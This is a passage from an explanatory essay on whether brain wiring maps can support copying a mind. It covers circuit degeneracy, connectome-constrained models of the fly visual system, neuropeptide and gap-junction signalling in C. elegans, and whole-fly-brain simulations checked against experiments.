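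Later models of the rhythm confirm the main result. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports that, in a set of circuits selected for similar timing, 7 of 15 parameters still covered more than 94 percent of their allowed range. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the rhythm tolerates changes to synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels. If the same is true of other circuits, copies built from connectomes have a problem, because connectomes contain almost no information about ion channels.

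### What degeneracy means for a copy

According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, degeneracy should be common because a circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has features. Many settings must therefore produce the same output.

If very different connection strengths give the same rhythm, a copy of a brain may not need the original's exact strengths. But the strengths do have to work in combination. Suppose one animal has a two-neuron loop with strengths of 4 and 0.2, and another has the same loop with strengths of 0.2 and 4. The product is 0.8 in both, so both loops are stable. A modeller who averages the two animals gets strengths of 2.1 and 2.1, with a product of about 4.4, and activity in the copy grows without limit.

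Two circuits that normally behave alike can also respond differently to a disturbance. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons can reveal differences in its connections that don't show in its normal output. A copy checked only against the normal rhythm might therefore fail when a chemical or a change in temperature affects the circuit. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that fewer of their circuits might pass if the circuits also had to respond correctly to the chemicals that modulate the real ganglion.

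Eve Marder, who worked on the 2004 study, later considered what such results mean for connectomes with Cornelia Bargmann, the worm biologist who had found Movshon's verdict too harsh. They concluded that a wiring diagram is necessary but allows many possible circuits, and that researchers have to record activity to find out which one is operating. One example is the worm's response to a touch on its tail. The sensory neurons responsible form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons. Only one of those classes is essential for the response, and it receives just four of the synapses, so counting synapses could not have identified it.

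### What wiring can rule out

Marder and Bargmann's conclusion still allows that wiring rules out many patterns of activity. The mathematician Carina Curto writes in the abstract of *Architectural constraints on recurrent network dynamics* (2024) that a connectome can't fully determine what a network does, but it "creates and constrains the space of possibilities".

In the two-neuron loop, removing either synapse makes the product of the weights zero. Activity then dies away after the stimulus, however strong the remaining synapse is. More generally, if no chain of synapses leads from one neuron to another, the first can't influence the second through synapses, no matter how strong the network's synapses are.

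Ramaswamy and Banerjee (2018), in *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons*, looked for limits that wiring places on computation regardless of the neurons' details. They considered networks without loops and assumed only a few basic facts about neurons, for example that a neuron can't fire again immediately after a spike. They showed that some wiring patterns make certain computations impossible. But they also proved that every such network can be matched by one that does exactly the same computation and whose longest path from input to output has only two steps. Under such weak assumptions, we can infer little about what a circuit can compute from the number of steps a signal takes through it, and learning more from the wiring requires knowing more about the neurons.

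In practice, researchers often know more than the wiring alone, and they can use wiring to make specific predictions. Sebastian Seung, who defended connectomes in the 2012 debate, did this with the map of the fly's visual system. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), he predicted from their connections that six types of neuron respond to the orientation of edges and help the fly to see shapes. Physiologists can test this by recording from the cells.

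Wiring can also help researchers choose between theories. Moritz Helmstaedter, who argued in 2016 that circuit structure could refute theories of the cortex, helped develop a method for doing this. According to the Max Planck Society's *Wiring diagrams can shed light on how brains operate*, the method starts with several models of how a piece of sensory cortex might compute and scores how well a measured connectome supports each one. Even models that do not strongly constrain the wiring left detectable traces in it. Researchers who identify the right kind of model must still find its weights.

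### Adding a task

One way to find the weights is to look for values that would let the circuit do its job. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tried this with 64 neuron types from the motion-detecting parts of the fly's brain.

This part of the brain consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, each processing one point of the image. The team combined published maps of a few columns and repeated the pattern 721 times, which gave a model with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Its activity follows an equation much like the one for the two-neuron loop, with voltages in place of firing rates. The weight of each connection is

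$$w = \alpha \times \sigma \times N$$

The synapse count $N$ comes from the map. The sign $\sigma$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and comes mainly from data on which genes each cell type uses. The strength of a single synapse, $\alpha$, is unknown, but the team assumed that it is the same for all connections from one given cell type to another. Ten synapses from an Mi1 neuron to a T4 neuron are therefore twice as strong as five, but five synapses from a Tm3 neuron could be stronger or weaker than five from an Mi1 neuron.

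This left 734 numbers to find: 604 values of $\alpha$, 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages, which correspond to $b$. A network of this size would have had more than two billion numbers to find without a map or any assumptions about cell types.

The team fitted the 734 numbers by training the model to estimate motion in clips from the animated film *Sintel*. A second, smaller network, the decoder, used the activity of the model neurons to estimate how each part of the image was moving. The decoder received only the activity at a single moment, so it could not detect motion by itself. Training repeatedly adjusted the numbers to reduce the decoder's errors. The team used no recordings from flies in the training, so it could compare the trained models' predictions with recordings from 26 earlier studies.

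The models' predictions mostly matched what experiments had found. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. Researchers had established this preference for 32 of the cell types, and the typical prediction across the models was right for all 32. The model that did best on the task got 30 right. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurons respond to moving bright edges and T5 neurons to moving dark edges, and that the cells feeding into them don't respond selectively to motion. The models made some mistakes, such as predicting the wrong response to brief flashes for one cell type, Tm4.

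According to the abstract, this required measurements of "only the connectivity", but that connectivity includes synapse counts, and the signs of the connections came from other data. Lappalainen and colleagues trained further models with less information, which helps show what each kind of information contributed.

| Information used | Prefers brighter or darker | Selective for direction | Which direction |
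|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring, counts, signs and task | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Wiring, counts and signs, with the unknown numbers chosen at random | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Wiring, signs and task, without counts | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |

The second row is impressive because some properties of the cells hardly depend on the unknown numbers. The third row is the closest to a test of wiring in the strict sense. Wiring, together with signs and a task, was enough to predict that T4 and T5 cells detect direction, but not which direction each subtype prefers.

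The wiring also had to be detailed. When the modellers told the network only which cell types connect, and not which individual cells, its predictions were poor. (A rewired control, which shuffles the connections, asks a related question about whether the real pattern matters.)

### Fifty models of one circuit

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models with the same connectivity on the same task to see whether training always produced the same solution. The models ended up with different values for the unknown numbers.

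For many cell types, the 50 models fell into distinct groups. One example is the T4c neurons, which respond to upward motion in a real fly.

| Behaviour of T4c in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The correct group had the lowest error, but it was only about 0.4 percent lower than that of the group with the opposite preference. This is probably because the decoder learned together with each model, so it could map activity in T4c to upward motion in one model and to downward motion in another. If a modeller copied the downward version into a fly's brain without also changing the neurons that receive signals from T4c, the fly would presumably get the wrong signal about which way the world was moving.

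The two groups use different mechanisms. T4c receives inhibition from two cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, on opposite sides of the area it responds to. In the correct models, as in the fly, Mi4 prefers brighter light and Mi9 darker light. In the models with the reversed direction, these preferences are swapped. Knowing only that T4c prefers upward motion is therefore enough to pick out the models that are also right about Mi4 and Mi9.

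Task error can help to rank the models without recordings. Across the 50 models, those that did the task better also tended to predict direction selectivity better, with a correlation of 0.60. But there are many exceptions at that level of correlation, and someone trying to copy an unfamiliar circuit would have little reason to choose one model over another because of a 0.4 percent difference in task error.

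The method also requires researchers to know what the circuit does. The fly's motion detectors are among the best-studied circuits in neuroscience, and detecting motion is only one function of this part of the brain. For most circuits deeper in a brain, nobody knows what task to train the model on. The untrained simulation of the whole fly avoids this problem, but researchers have to guess its unknown numbers instead.

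### Why sparse wiring helps

The fly's visual system might be an unusually easy case. To find out when the method should work, Lappalainen and colleagues tested it on artificial networks for which they knew the right answer. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and recorded which units were connected. For each one, they built a second network with the same connections and trained it on the same task, without giving it the original's weights. They then compared the activity of matching units.

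The median correlation between matching units was 0.85 when only 10 percent of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80 percent existed. With fewer connections, there are fewer weights to guess and fewer ways to do the task.

Rough estimates of the weights helped even more. When the second network also received a noisy measurement of each connection's strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. The relation between anatomy and connection strength is therefore very important for copying. A measure such as synapse size may be useful even if it is far from exact, provided a task or other evidence can correct the errors.

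Biological networks are sparse, so the result is encouraging for connectomics. But the artificial networks had no loops, and loops made the two-neuron example and the macaque model so sensitive to small changes.

### Adding a few recordings

If a circuit's task is unknown, recordings from some of its neurons may narrow down the possibilities instead. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how many neurons must be recorded to do this in networks with loops.

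Beiran and Litwin-Kumar simulated pairs of networks, a teacher that stood for a brain and a student. The student had the teacher's connectome, but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to a given input. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the activity of the others. Two of the teachers had connectomes from real flies. One was a circuit that controls movement in the larva, and the other was the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

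Given recordings from only a few neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance, while students without the connectome did not. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network.

Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns needed to describe the activity. In the two-neuron loop with equal weights, any difference between the neurons soon disappears, and from then on they rise and fall together, so the loop's activity has only one dimension. If the activity of a thousand neurons is always a mixture of the same three patterns, recording a few well-chosen neurons can reveal how much of each pattern is present at any moment, and a model that includes those patterns can then reproduce the activity of the other neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory also estimates which neurons would be most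 useful to record.

This is a big advantage for large brains, because researchers can record only a small fraction of the neurons in most of them. If the number of recordings had to grow with the number of neurons, the approach would be hopeless for a mouse brain. But a whole brain engaged in many activities may have a much higher dimensionality than one circuit doing one thing, and would then need more recordings.

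The teacher-student design also makes the problem easier than it would be in an animal. The student lacks only information about neurons, whereas a modeller working from a real map is also unsure how strong each synapse is. The student is also the same kind of network as the teacher, so some values of its unknown parameters must reproduce the teacher's activity. A model of a real brain may leave out some of the brain's processes, in which case no parameter values would reproduce its activity exactly.

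Some researchers are starting to combine wiring and recordings of activity in mammals. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases for recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes artificial networks based on nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons from mouse cortex whose positions, connections and activity are all known. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*, these networks do better on decision tasks than networks without the biological data. That suggests the data are useful, but it doesn't show that the networks would predict the activity of the mouse's other neurons.

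### From the wiring of a loop to its weights

The two-neuron loop can illustrate what each kind of evidence contributes. A map might show that two neurons excite each other, but not how strongly.

The loop can keep activity going after a stimulus ends, which it couldn't do if either synapse were missing. Whether it does depends on the synapses' weights, and the wiring map is consistent with any two positive weights.

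Suppose the loop has to remember a stimulus through activity that fades with a time constant of one second, which is 100 times $\tau$. The square root of the product of the two weights then has to be 0.99. Both weights could be 0.99, or one could be 2.97 and the other 0.33, because the task determines only the product of the weights.

The rate at which the activity fades gives the same product, even if the task is unknown. The ratio of the two firing rates also settles at the square root of the ratio of the weights. If neuron 1 fires three times as fast as neuron 2, the weight onto neuron 1 must be 2.97 and the weight onto neuron 2 must be 0.33.

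In larger networks, too, wiring alone limits which neurons can affect which. In the fly's visual system, knowing the number of synapses in each connection and whether it excites or inhibits was enough to predict which cells respond more to brighter light. Adding a known task gave accurate predictions for most of the cells that researchers could check, but it could barely separate two opposite predictions for the cell type T4c. Recordings can settle such cases, and in simulated networks a few recordings were enough to predict much of the remaining activity.

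Premise 2 of the argument for copying a mind, that wiring determines a brain's causal organisation, is therefore false for the networks in these models. A weaker premise, that wiring and enough recordings together determine that organisation, could still be true. The number of recordings needed depends on how much of the brain's activity they cover and on whether all the signals that matter travel along the mapped connections.

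## Signals that the wiring map leaves out

The worm *C. elegans* has a pair of neurons, the CAN neurons, with no chemical synapses. Deleting them from a simulation built only on chemical synapses would change nothing, but destroying them in a living worm kills it. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) report in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* that only one other neuron, in the worm's throat, is as essential.

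The CAN neurons have receptors for chemicals that other neurons release some distance away. Neurons can also signal to each other through gap junctions, electric fields and glia, the nervous system's non-neuronal cells. A table of chemical synapses includes none of these signals. Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions, neuromodulators and glia among the features whose importance for a faithful emulation is still poorly understood.

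### Gap junctions

The channels of a gap junction join the insides of two neighbouring cells, so charge can pass between them. The current into neuron 2 is

$$I = g(V_1 - V_2)$$

Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the voltages of the two neurons and $g$ is the conductance of the junction. If neuron 1 is at −40 millivolts and neuron 2 is at −60, the current raises neuron 2's voltage. If neuron 1 then drops to −70, the current through the same junction lowers neuron 2's voltage. Unlike the weights in $W$, a gap junction can't have a fixed sign, because it tends to bring the two cells' voltages together.

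The worm's map is unusual because it includes gap junctions, but it doesn't show all their properties. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues treat each junction as working equally well in both directions, though they note that some may pass current more easily one way.

*A data-driven biophysical network model* simulates the worm's movement circuit using gap junction weights taken from the map. It proposes that gap junctions and chemical synapses play different roles when the worm switches between crawling forwards and backwards. An experiment that removed the junctions from a worm would be better evidence than this simulation.

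### Neuropeptides and other neuromodulators

Neuropeptides are short chains of amino acids. Neurons pack them into dense-core vesicles, which look dark in electron microscope images, and can release them away from any synapse. The peptides diffuse through the fluid between cells, often for micrometres, and act on any cell with the right receptor. Most of these receptors start chemical reactions inside the cell instead of opening a channel themselves. The reactions can change the cell's ion channels, its synapses or how easily it fires. Monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin, can also spread beyond the synapse.

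In the activity equation, a neuromodulator can change $W$, $b$ or $f$ while the network is running. If a peptide made both synapses in the two-neuron loop 40 percent stronger, their weights would rise from 0.8 to 1.12, and activity that used to die away would grow, even though the anatomy hadn't changed.

Peptides can reverse the sign of a connection. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, mention the worm's AFD neuron, which has the molecular machinery to inhibit a neuron called AIY with glutamate but excites it because of a peptide. A modeller who assigned the sign by transmitter would wrongly label this connection inhibitory.

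There is also good evidence that peptides change behaviour. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues describe FLP-20, a peptide that the worm's touch neurons release. A short burst of it makes the worm more alert after a touch. Over longer periods, FLP-20 from the same neurons helps alter the smell circuits in worms that can't feel touch. In humans, drugs that block the receptors for orexin, another neuropeptide, treat insomnia.

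### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They bred worms in which every neuron had an added protein system that activates it in response to light and an added protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises, which indicates activity. They held each worm still under a microscope, aimed a laser at one neuron for up to half a second, and recorded the others. They moved on to another neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm.

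Researchers tested 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms, 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of the tested pairs, about 6 percent, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The researchers call such pairs functionally connected, whatever route the signal took. Pairs with a direct synapse were more likely to be functionally connected, but many of them showed convincing evidence of no response.

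A synapse count describes only the direct route between two neurons, so it isn't a fair prediction of a response that may have travelled through several cells. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took the weights from the connectome and the signs from gene expression, stimulated each model neuron and calculated how the others would respond. They measured the agreement with real worms by

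$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - mx)^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

For each pair, $x$ is the predicted response and $y$ is the measured one. The average measured response is $\bar{y}$, and $m$ is the best-fitting number for converting voltages into brightness. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for every pair scores 0. The connectome model scored below 0, which is worse than guessing the average, although pairs with larger predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones.

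Wrong weights could explain this failure, since synapse counts are an uncertain guide to connection strength. Randi and colleagues tested this by fitting the weights and signs to their measurements, using only the connections in the map. The agreement improved but was still poor.

The researchers then repeated the experiment in 18 worms without a working *unc-31* gene. Dense-core vesicles need the protein this gene makes to release their contents. If signals from these vesicles partly explained why the wiring predicted so badly, the wiring should predict the mutants better. It did, but the agreement was still poor, so the map's omission of peptides is probably only part of the explanation. The mutation also disrupts the release of monoamines, so the experiment can't separate their effects from those of peptides.

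The neuron RID is the clearest example of signaling that is missing from the wiring map. RID has few outgoing synapses, all weak, and none on the neurons URX, ADL and AWB. The model predicted that these three would not respond to RID. They responded strongly in normal worms, but the response shrank or disappeared in the mutants. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest routes from RID to these neurons through the wiring take two or three steps and rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

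The team then searched for more pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but showed positive evidence of no connection in the mutants. They required positive evidence because, with only 18 mutants, a real response could easily go undetected. The search found 53 pairs, about 4 percent of the functional connections in normal worms. The true number is likely to be higher, since a pair that communicates by both peptides and synapses would not qualify. Signals within these pairs were about as fast as other signals, and some peptide signals took less than a second. These peptides were therefore doing much the same job as ordinary transmitters, as well as making the slower adjustments for which peptides are better known.

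The added proteins made the worms less healthy. These worms crawled at about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, and their neurons may also signal differently. Randi and colleagues add that fast peptide signalling may suit the worm because of its small size. In a mammal's brain, diffusion over longer distances could make such signals slower, weaker or more local.

### A map of possible peptide links

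Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues approached the same problem through the worm's genes. They started with a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations and kept those in which a low concentration of the peptide activated the receptor. This left 92 pairs, each with a gene for peptides and a gene for a receptor. They then used data on which genes each neuron uses to find every neuron that could send or receive each signal.

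The team also had to decide how far a peptide can travel. The worm's main bundle of nerve fibres, the nerve ring, has four layers. Only the ASG neurons make the peptide CAPA-1, and their axons lie in one layer, but neurons in all four layers have its receptor. If CAPA-1 could not cross between layers, most of those receptors would have no purpose. Many other peptides follow the same pattern, so the team ruled out the idea that peptides reach only the cells that touch the sender.

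The more cautious peptide map includes only connections between neurons with fibres in the same bundle. It still contains 34 percent of all possible connections, compared with 2.5 percent for chemical synapses. If peptides can spread throughout a region such as the head, the figure is 44 percent. The CAN neurons, which look isolated in the synaptic map, have many peptide links in both directions.

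Only about 5 percent of the peptide links in the cautious map join neurons that also share a synapse, but peptide links are so numerous that this 5 percent covers about two-thirds of the worm's roughly 2,300 synaptic connections. A modeller who measures the effect of one of these connections in a living worm may therefore be measuring the combined effect of a synapse and a peptide.

The peptide map shows only possible links, because a neuron may use the gene for a peptide without releasing enough of it to affect a distant cell. The experiments with light found a response by any route in only 6 percent of neuron pairs. Some of the difference between the map and these results could come from peptides that make a neuron more or less responsive without activating it, which the experiments would usually miss. The map may also miss links, because it leaves out every receptor whose peptide is still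 unknown.

### Two maps that look different

Leifer's group at Princeton, which ran the 2023 experiments, posted two preprints in late 2024 that seem at first to contradict each other. One, *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024), compares the wiring of 188 head neurons with the map of functional connections. It uses a statistical method to sort each network's neurons into groups with similar connection patterns.

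| | Wiring | Measured signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3,250 | 1,151 |
| Groups of neurons | 20 | 6 |
| How much likelier left-right partners are to share a group than not | 38 times | 2 times |
| Overall direction from sensory to motor neurons | Yes | Not clear |

The groups hardly matched, scoring 0.105 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance. Forcing both networks to have the same number of groups made the match worse. The exception was the pharynx, the worm's throat. Its neurons formed their own group in both networks, and they have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system.

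The most connected neurons differed too. Both networks have a "rich club", a set of hubs that are densely connected to one another, but only two neurons, AVEL and AVER, belong to both clubs. Dvali and colleagues found that differences in how often neurons were observed could not account for the hubs, although neurons observed more often did tend to have more functional connections.

The other preprint, *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, describes a model with weights only where the worm has synapses. The modellers fitted those weights to recordings from the light experiments and tested the model on worms they had not used for fitting. Its predictions matched the worms' responses 92 percent as well as the responses matched between worms. Control models with rewired connections did much worse. Adding connections that the worm doesn't have did not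 improve the model's predictions.

### How both results can be true

A network of four neurons can show why wiring may predict a pattern of responses without resembling it. Suppose all four are already firing, so their rates can fall as well as rise, and each responds in proportion to its input. Neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with a weight of 0.6 and neuron 3 with a weight of 0.3. Neuron 2 inhibits neuron 3 with a weight of −0.5 and excites neuron 4 with a weight of 0.5. An experimenter then raises neuron 1's rate by 10 spikes per second.

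| Neuron | Synapse from neuron 1? | Calculation | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 0.6 × 10 | +6 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 | 0 |
| 4 | No | 0.5 × 6 | +3 |

Neuron 3 has a synapse from neuron 1 but doesn't respond, because the direct excitation and the indirect inhibition cancel. Neuron 4 has no synapse from neuron 1 but responds anyway. The two maps therefore don't match connection by connection, but a model with the right wiring and weights predicts every response exactly.

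For a whole network, the matrix of total responses is

$$(I - W)^{-1} = I + W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. (The sum has a finite value only if the activity doesn't grow without limit.) $W$ contains the direct effects, $W^2$ the effects that take two steps, and so on. $W$ can be mostly zeros while the sum has hardly any.

This explains how the two preprints fit together, but not why the new model succeeded when the 2023 team, which had also fitted weights to the wiring, found poor agreement. Part of the reason may be that the studies measured success differently. The earlier study compared predictions directly with measured responses, while the later one compared the model's accuracy with how well responses can be reproduced from worm to worm. Those responses vary a lot between worms. If responses in one group of worms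 had a correlation of only 0.5 with those in another, 92 percent of that would be 0.46. The model would then be nearly as accurate as the data allow but still leave most of the variation unexplained.

The extra connections didn't help, which may seem odd given the evidence from RID. In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, says that wireless signals might not account for most communication in the worm but could still be very important for a particular connection. The 53 pairs from the mutant experiment are consistent with this, since so few pairs would barely affect an average over thousands. Creamer adds that differences between worms could hide some of the signals.

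The fitted weights may also include some of the peptides' effects. Where a peptide and a synapse link the same two neurons, fitting gives the synapse a weight that covers both. The model would then predict activity in normal worms well but misrepresent its cause, and it would fail on *unc-31* mutants because it has no peptides to remove. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved in either preprint, makes a related point in the same article, that people can't tell where the causality in the model comes from. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants an emulation, which must reproduce the causes of the activity as well as the activity itself.

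### Electric fields and glia

When a neuron is active, current flows through the fluid around it. This creates a weak electric field, which can slightly change the voltage across the membranes of nearby cells. The effect depends on how close the cells are and how they are aligned, so a modeller could try to estimate it from the images used to build a connectome, but not from the table of connections. The worm experiments did not measure this effect separately. The case for including electric fields in a copy is much weaker than the case for including peptides.

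The evidence that glia take part in brain function is stronger, but it is hard to say what a copy would need from them. In a review of fly connectomes, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, describe how astrocytes, a common type of glia, exchange signals with neurons and regulate the transmission and plasticity of synapses. Glia also help to form and remove synapses. Kyllmann and Keesey suggest, plausibly, that differences in glia could make individuals with similar wiring behave differently, but they don't give a measured case of two circuits with the same wiring behaving differently for this reason.

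### Adding the missing signals to a copy

Some of what the map lacks is as permanent as the wiring, so a richer map could record it. This includes which cells share gap junctions, which neurons can make a given peptide and which have its receptor. Expansion microscopy could label the relevant molecules in the same tissue as the synapses. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues expect their method to work in larger brains too, although in most animals researchers can't yet match gene expression to individual neurons.

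Even the worm's peptide map combines gene expression and anatomy from different animals. This is a problem for copying a particular worm, because gene expression can change with age and surroundings. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) therefore proposes recording and controlling the activity of a worm's whole nervous system and then mapping the molecules and wiring of the same animal.

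A list of peptides and receptors doesn't show how much of each peptide is present at a given moment, which depends on what the animal has been doing and on states such as hunger and arousal. In The Transmitter's article on the preprints, Sophie Dvali suggests that some neurons with many synapses have few functional connections because they are active only in certain states. Leifer hopes to test this kind of effect by putting worms into a particular state and repeating the measurements.

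If a copy starts with the wrong chemical levels but has rules for how neurons release each peptide and how quickly the peptide breaks down, the levels can correct themselves as the copy runs, much as a hungry animal stops being hungry after a meal. The error could still have a lasting effect if the peptide causes plasticity, as FLP-20 can, before its level is corrected. But a copy with only fixed weights, fitted to recordings of a hungry worm, will keep responding like a hungry worm however much it eats.

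## What it shows when a simulated brain behaves like the animal

A simulation of the whole fly brain can leave out peptides and gap junctions, treat every neuron alike, and still predict a good deal of what flies do. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built such a simulation from the FlyWire map in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Others have since attached their model to simulated bodies, and in March 2026 a company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly this way.

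### The simplest whole-brain model

The model has 127,400 neurons, all of a kind called leaky integrate-and-fire. Such a neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total again, and fires a spike if its voltage reaches a threshold. Between spikes, the voltage $v_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

$$\tau_m \frac{dv_i}{dt} = -(v_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + g_i \qquad\qquad \tau_s \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the neuron's current input. When neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by the weight of the connection,

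$$w_{ij} = \sigma_j \times N_{ij} \times 0.275 \text{ mV}$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the synapse count and $\sigma_j$ is the sign of neuron $j$, $+1$ or $-1$. The input then fades with a time constant $\tau_s$ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage returns towards its resting value of −52 millivolts with a time constant $\tau_m$ of 20 milliseconds. At −45 millivolts the neuron spikes and its voltage resets.

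Because the input fades faster than the voltage can respond, a spike arriving through one synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a single spike can fire a resting neuron only if the connection has at least about 160 synapses. If each connection has 20 synapses, nine neurons have to fire together to reach the threshold.

Shiu and colleagues took every value from earlier work on flies except the 0.275 millivolts. They chose that number so that MN9 would fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second. MN9 is a motor neuron that lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The strength of its response to sugar is no evidence for the model, because they tuned the model to produce it. But they tuned nothing else, and the model makes predictions about thousands of other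 neurons.

### Tests in live flies

To test the predictions, the researchers bred flies in which light could switch a chosen type of neuron on or off, and watched whether the proboscis moved. They also recorded from some neurons directly.

| Prediction | Result in live flies |
|---|---|
| Activating any of 11 cell types makes MN9 fire | 10 of the 11 lifted the proboscis |
| Activating any of 95 others does not | 91 of the 95 did not |
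| Silencing any of 6 cell types weakens the response to water | 5 of the 6 did |
| Silencing any of 5 others does not | 4 of the 5 did not |
| Two cell types, Fudog and Zorro, respond to water | Both did |

The first two rows make up most of the evidence. Their overall accuracy of 95 percent is less impressive than it looks, because only 14 of the 106 cell types moved the proboscis, and guessing "no" every time would have been right for 87 percent of them. Ten of the 11 positive predictions were also correct, which is much harder to explain by chance. Someone picking 11 of the 106 types at random would expect to find one or two that work, and would find ten or more about once in three billion attempts.

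The model also helped correct an earlier suggestion that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9 unless the sugar signal was strong. When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons in live flies, the flies stopped extending the proboscis to a weak sugar solution but still extended it to a strong one.

Grooming provided another test, as it had played no part in choosing the constant. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antenna, JO-CE and JO-F, make 103 and 78 synapses respectively on aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming. These counts would lead one to expect both groups to activate it. The model predicted that only JO-CE would do so strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same. In the model, JO-F also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, so it inhibits aBN1 indirectly, much as neuron 1 inhibited neuron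 3 in the four-neuron example. Nobody has yet tested in a fly whether these three neurons are why JO-F doesn't strongly activate aBN1.

Across 164 predictions, 91 percent matched the experiments. The figure is 84 percent without the 106 cell types in the first two rows.

Shiu and colleagues raised and lowered the constant by 30 percent, adjusting the sensory input to compensate, and accuracy fell only to 88 and 85 percent. The test scaled every connection together, which kept their relative strengths the same. Errors in a real copy would differ from one connection to the next, so the result doesn't show that synaptic strengths hardly matter. Changing the signs did more damage. When they treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

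Some of the errors have a clear cause. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting them has no effect. A cell type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits feeding, and the model doesn't predict this. It also fails for a cell type called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals with peptides, which the model leaves out, so they blocked a gene needed to make peptides in only those cells. The flies then behaved as if Usnea were silent.

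### The same model with a nerve cord and a body

The FlyWire map stops at the neck. In October 2026, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* applied the same equations and constant to a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, which has 172,433 neurons. The researchers first stimulated neurons whose role in the fly is known and checked which others fired.

| Stimulated neurons | In the fly | In the simulation |
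|---|---|---|
| Sugar-sensing | Proboscis extends | MN9 fires, but fewer than 2 times per second |
| Sugar- and bitter-sensing | Proboscis stays in | MN9 almost stops |
| Water-sensing | Proboscis extends if the fly is thirsty | MN9 is silent |
| LPLC2, which detects approaching objects | The giant fibre, an escape neuron, fires | The giant fibre fires 45 times per second |
| Giant fibre | The fly jumps | The motor neuron for jumping is silent |
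| DNg12 | The front legs groom | Mostly front-leg motor neurons fire |
| DNa02, on one side | The fly turns to that side | Legs on that side get more drive |

The weak response to sugar is surprising because Shiu and colleagues had chosen the constant to make it strong. In the new simulation, MN9 didn't fire at all when the sugar neurons fired 100 times per second. A likely reason is that the new map misses more synapses. It has about 37 outgoing synaptic links for each Kenyon cell, compared with about 200 in an earlier map. A constant that suits one connectome may be wrong for another, even one from the same species.

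In the simulation, the giant fibre fails to make the jump neuron fire because in the fly it drives that neuron largely through gap junctions, which the map lacks. When the researchers added a connection by hand, with the strength of 104 synapses on each side, the jump neuron fired.

The researchers scored 15 pathways, and seven met every criterion they had written down in advance. Two of the seven were steering pathways, one of them DNa02. Both passed because they raised the activity of the leg motor neurons on their own side. But in the simulated body, more drive to the legs on one side turns the fly *away* from that side. A real DNa02 neuron turns the fly by shortening the strides of the legs on its own side, which it couldn't do in the simulation because the network had no background activity to reduce. When the researchers added a little background activity to every neuron, DNa02 did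 reduce the drive on its own side, but the effect fell just short of their threshold.

They then connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body, and placed it in nine walled arenas with 32 odour sources in total. Twenty simulated flies, each with different random input, reached 95 percent of the sources on average. With the connections shuffled, they reached 18 percent. When the researchers replayed a successful fly's leg movements from a slightly different starting direction, without sensory feedback, the body reached 2 percent.

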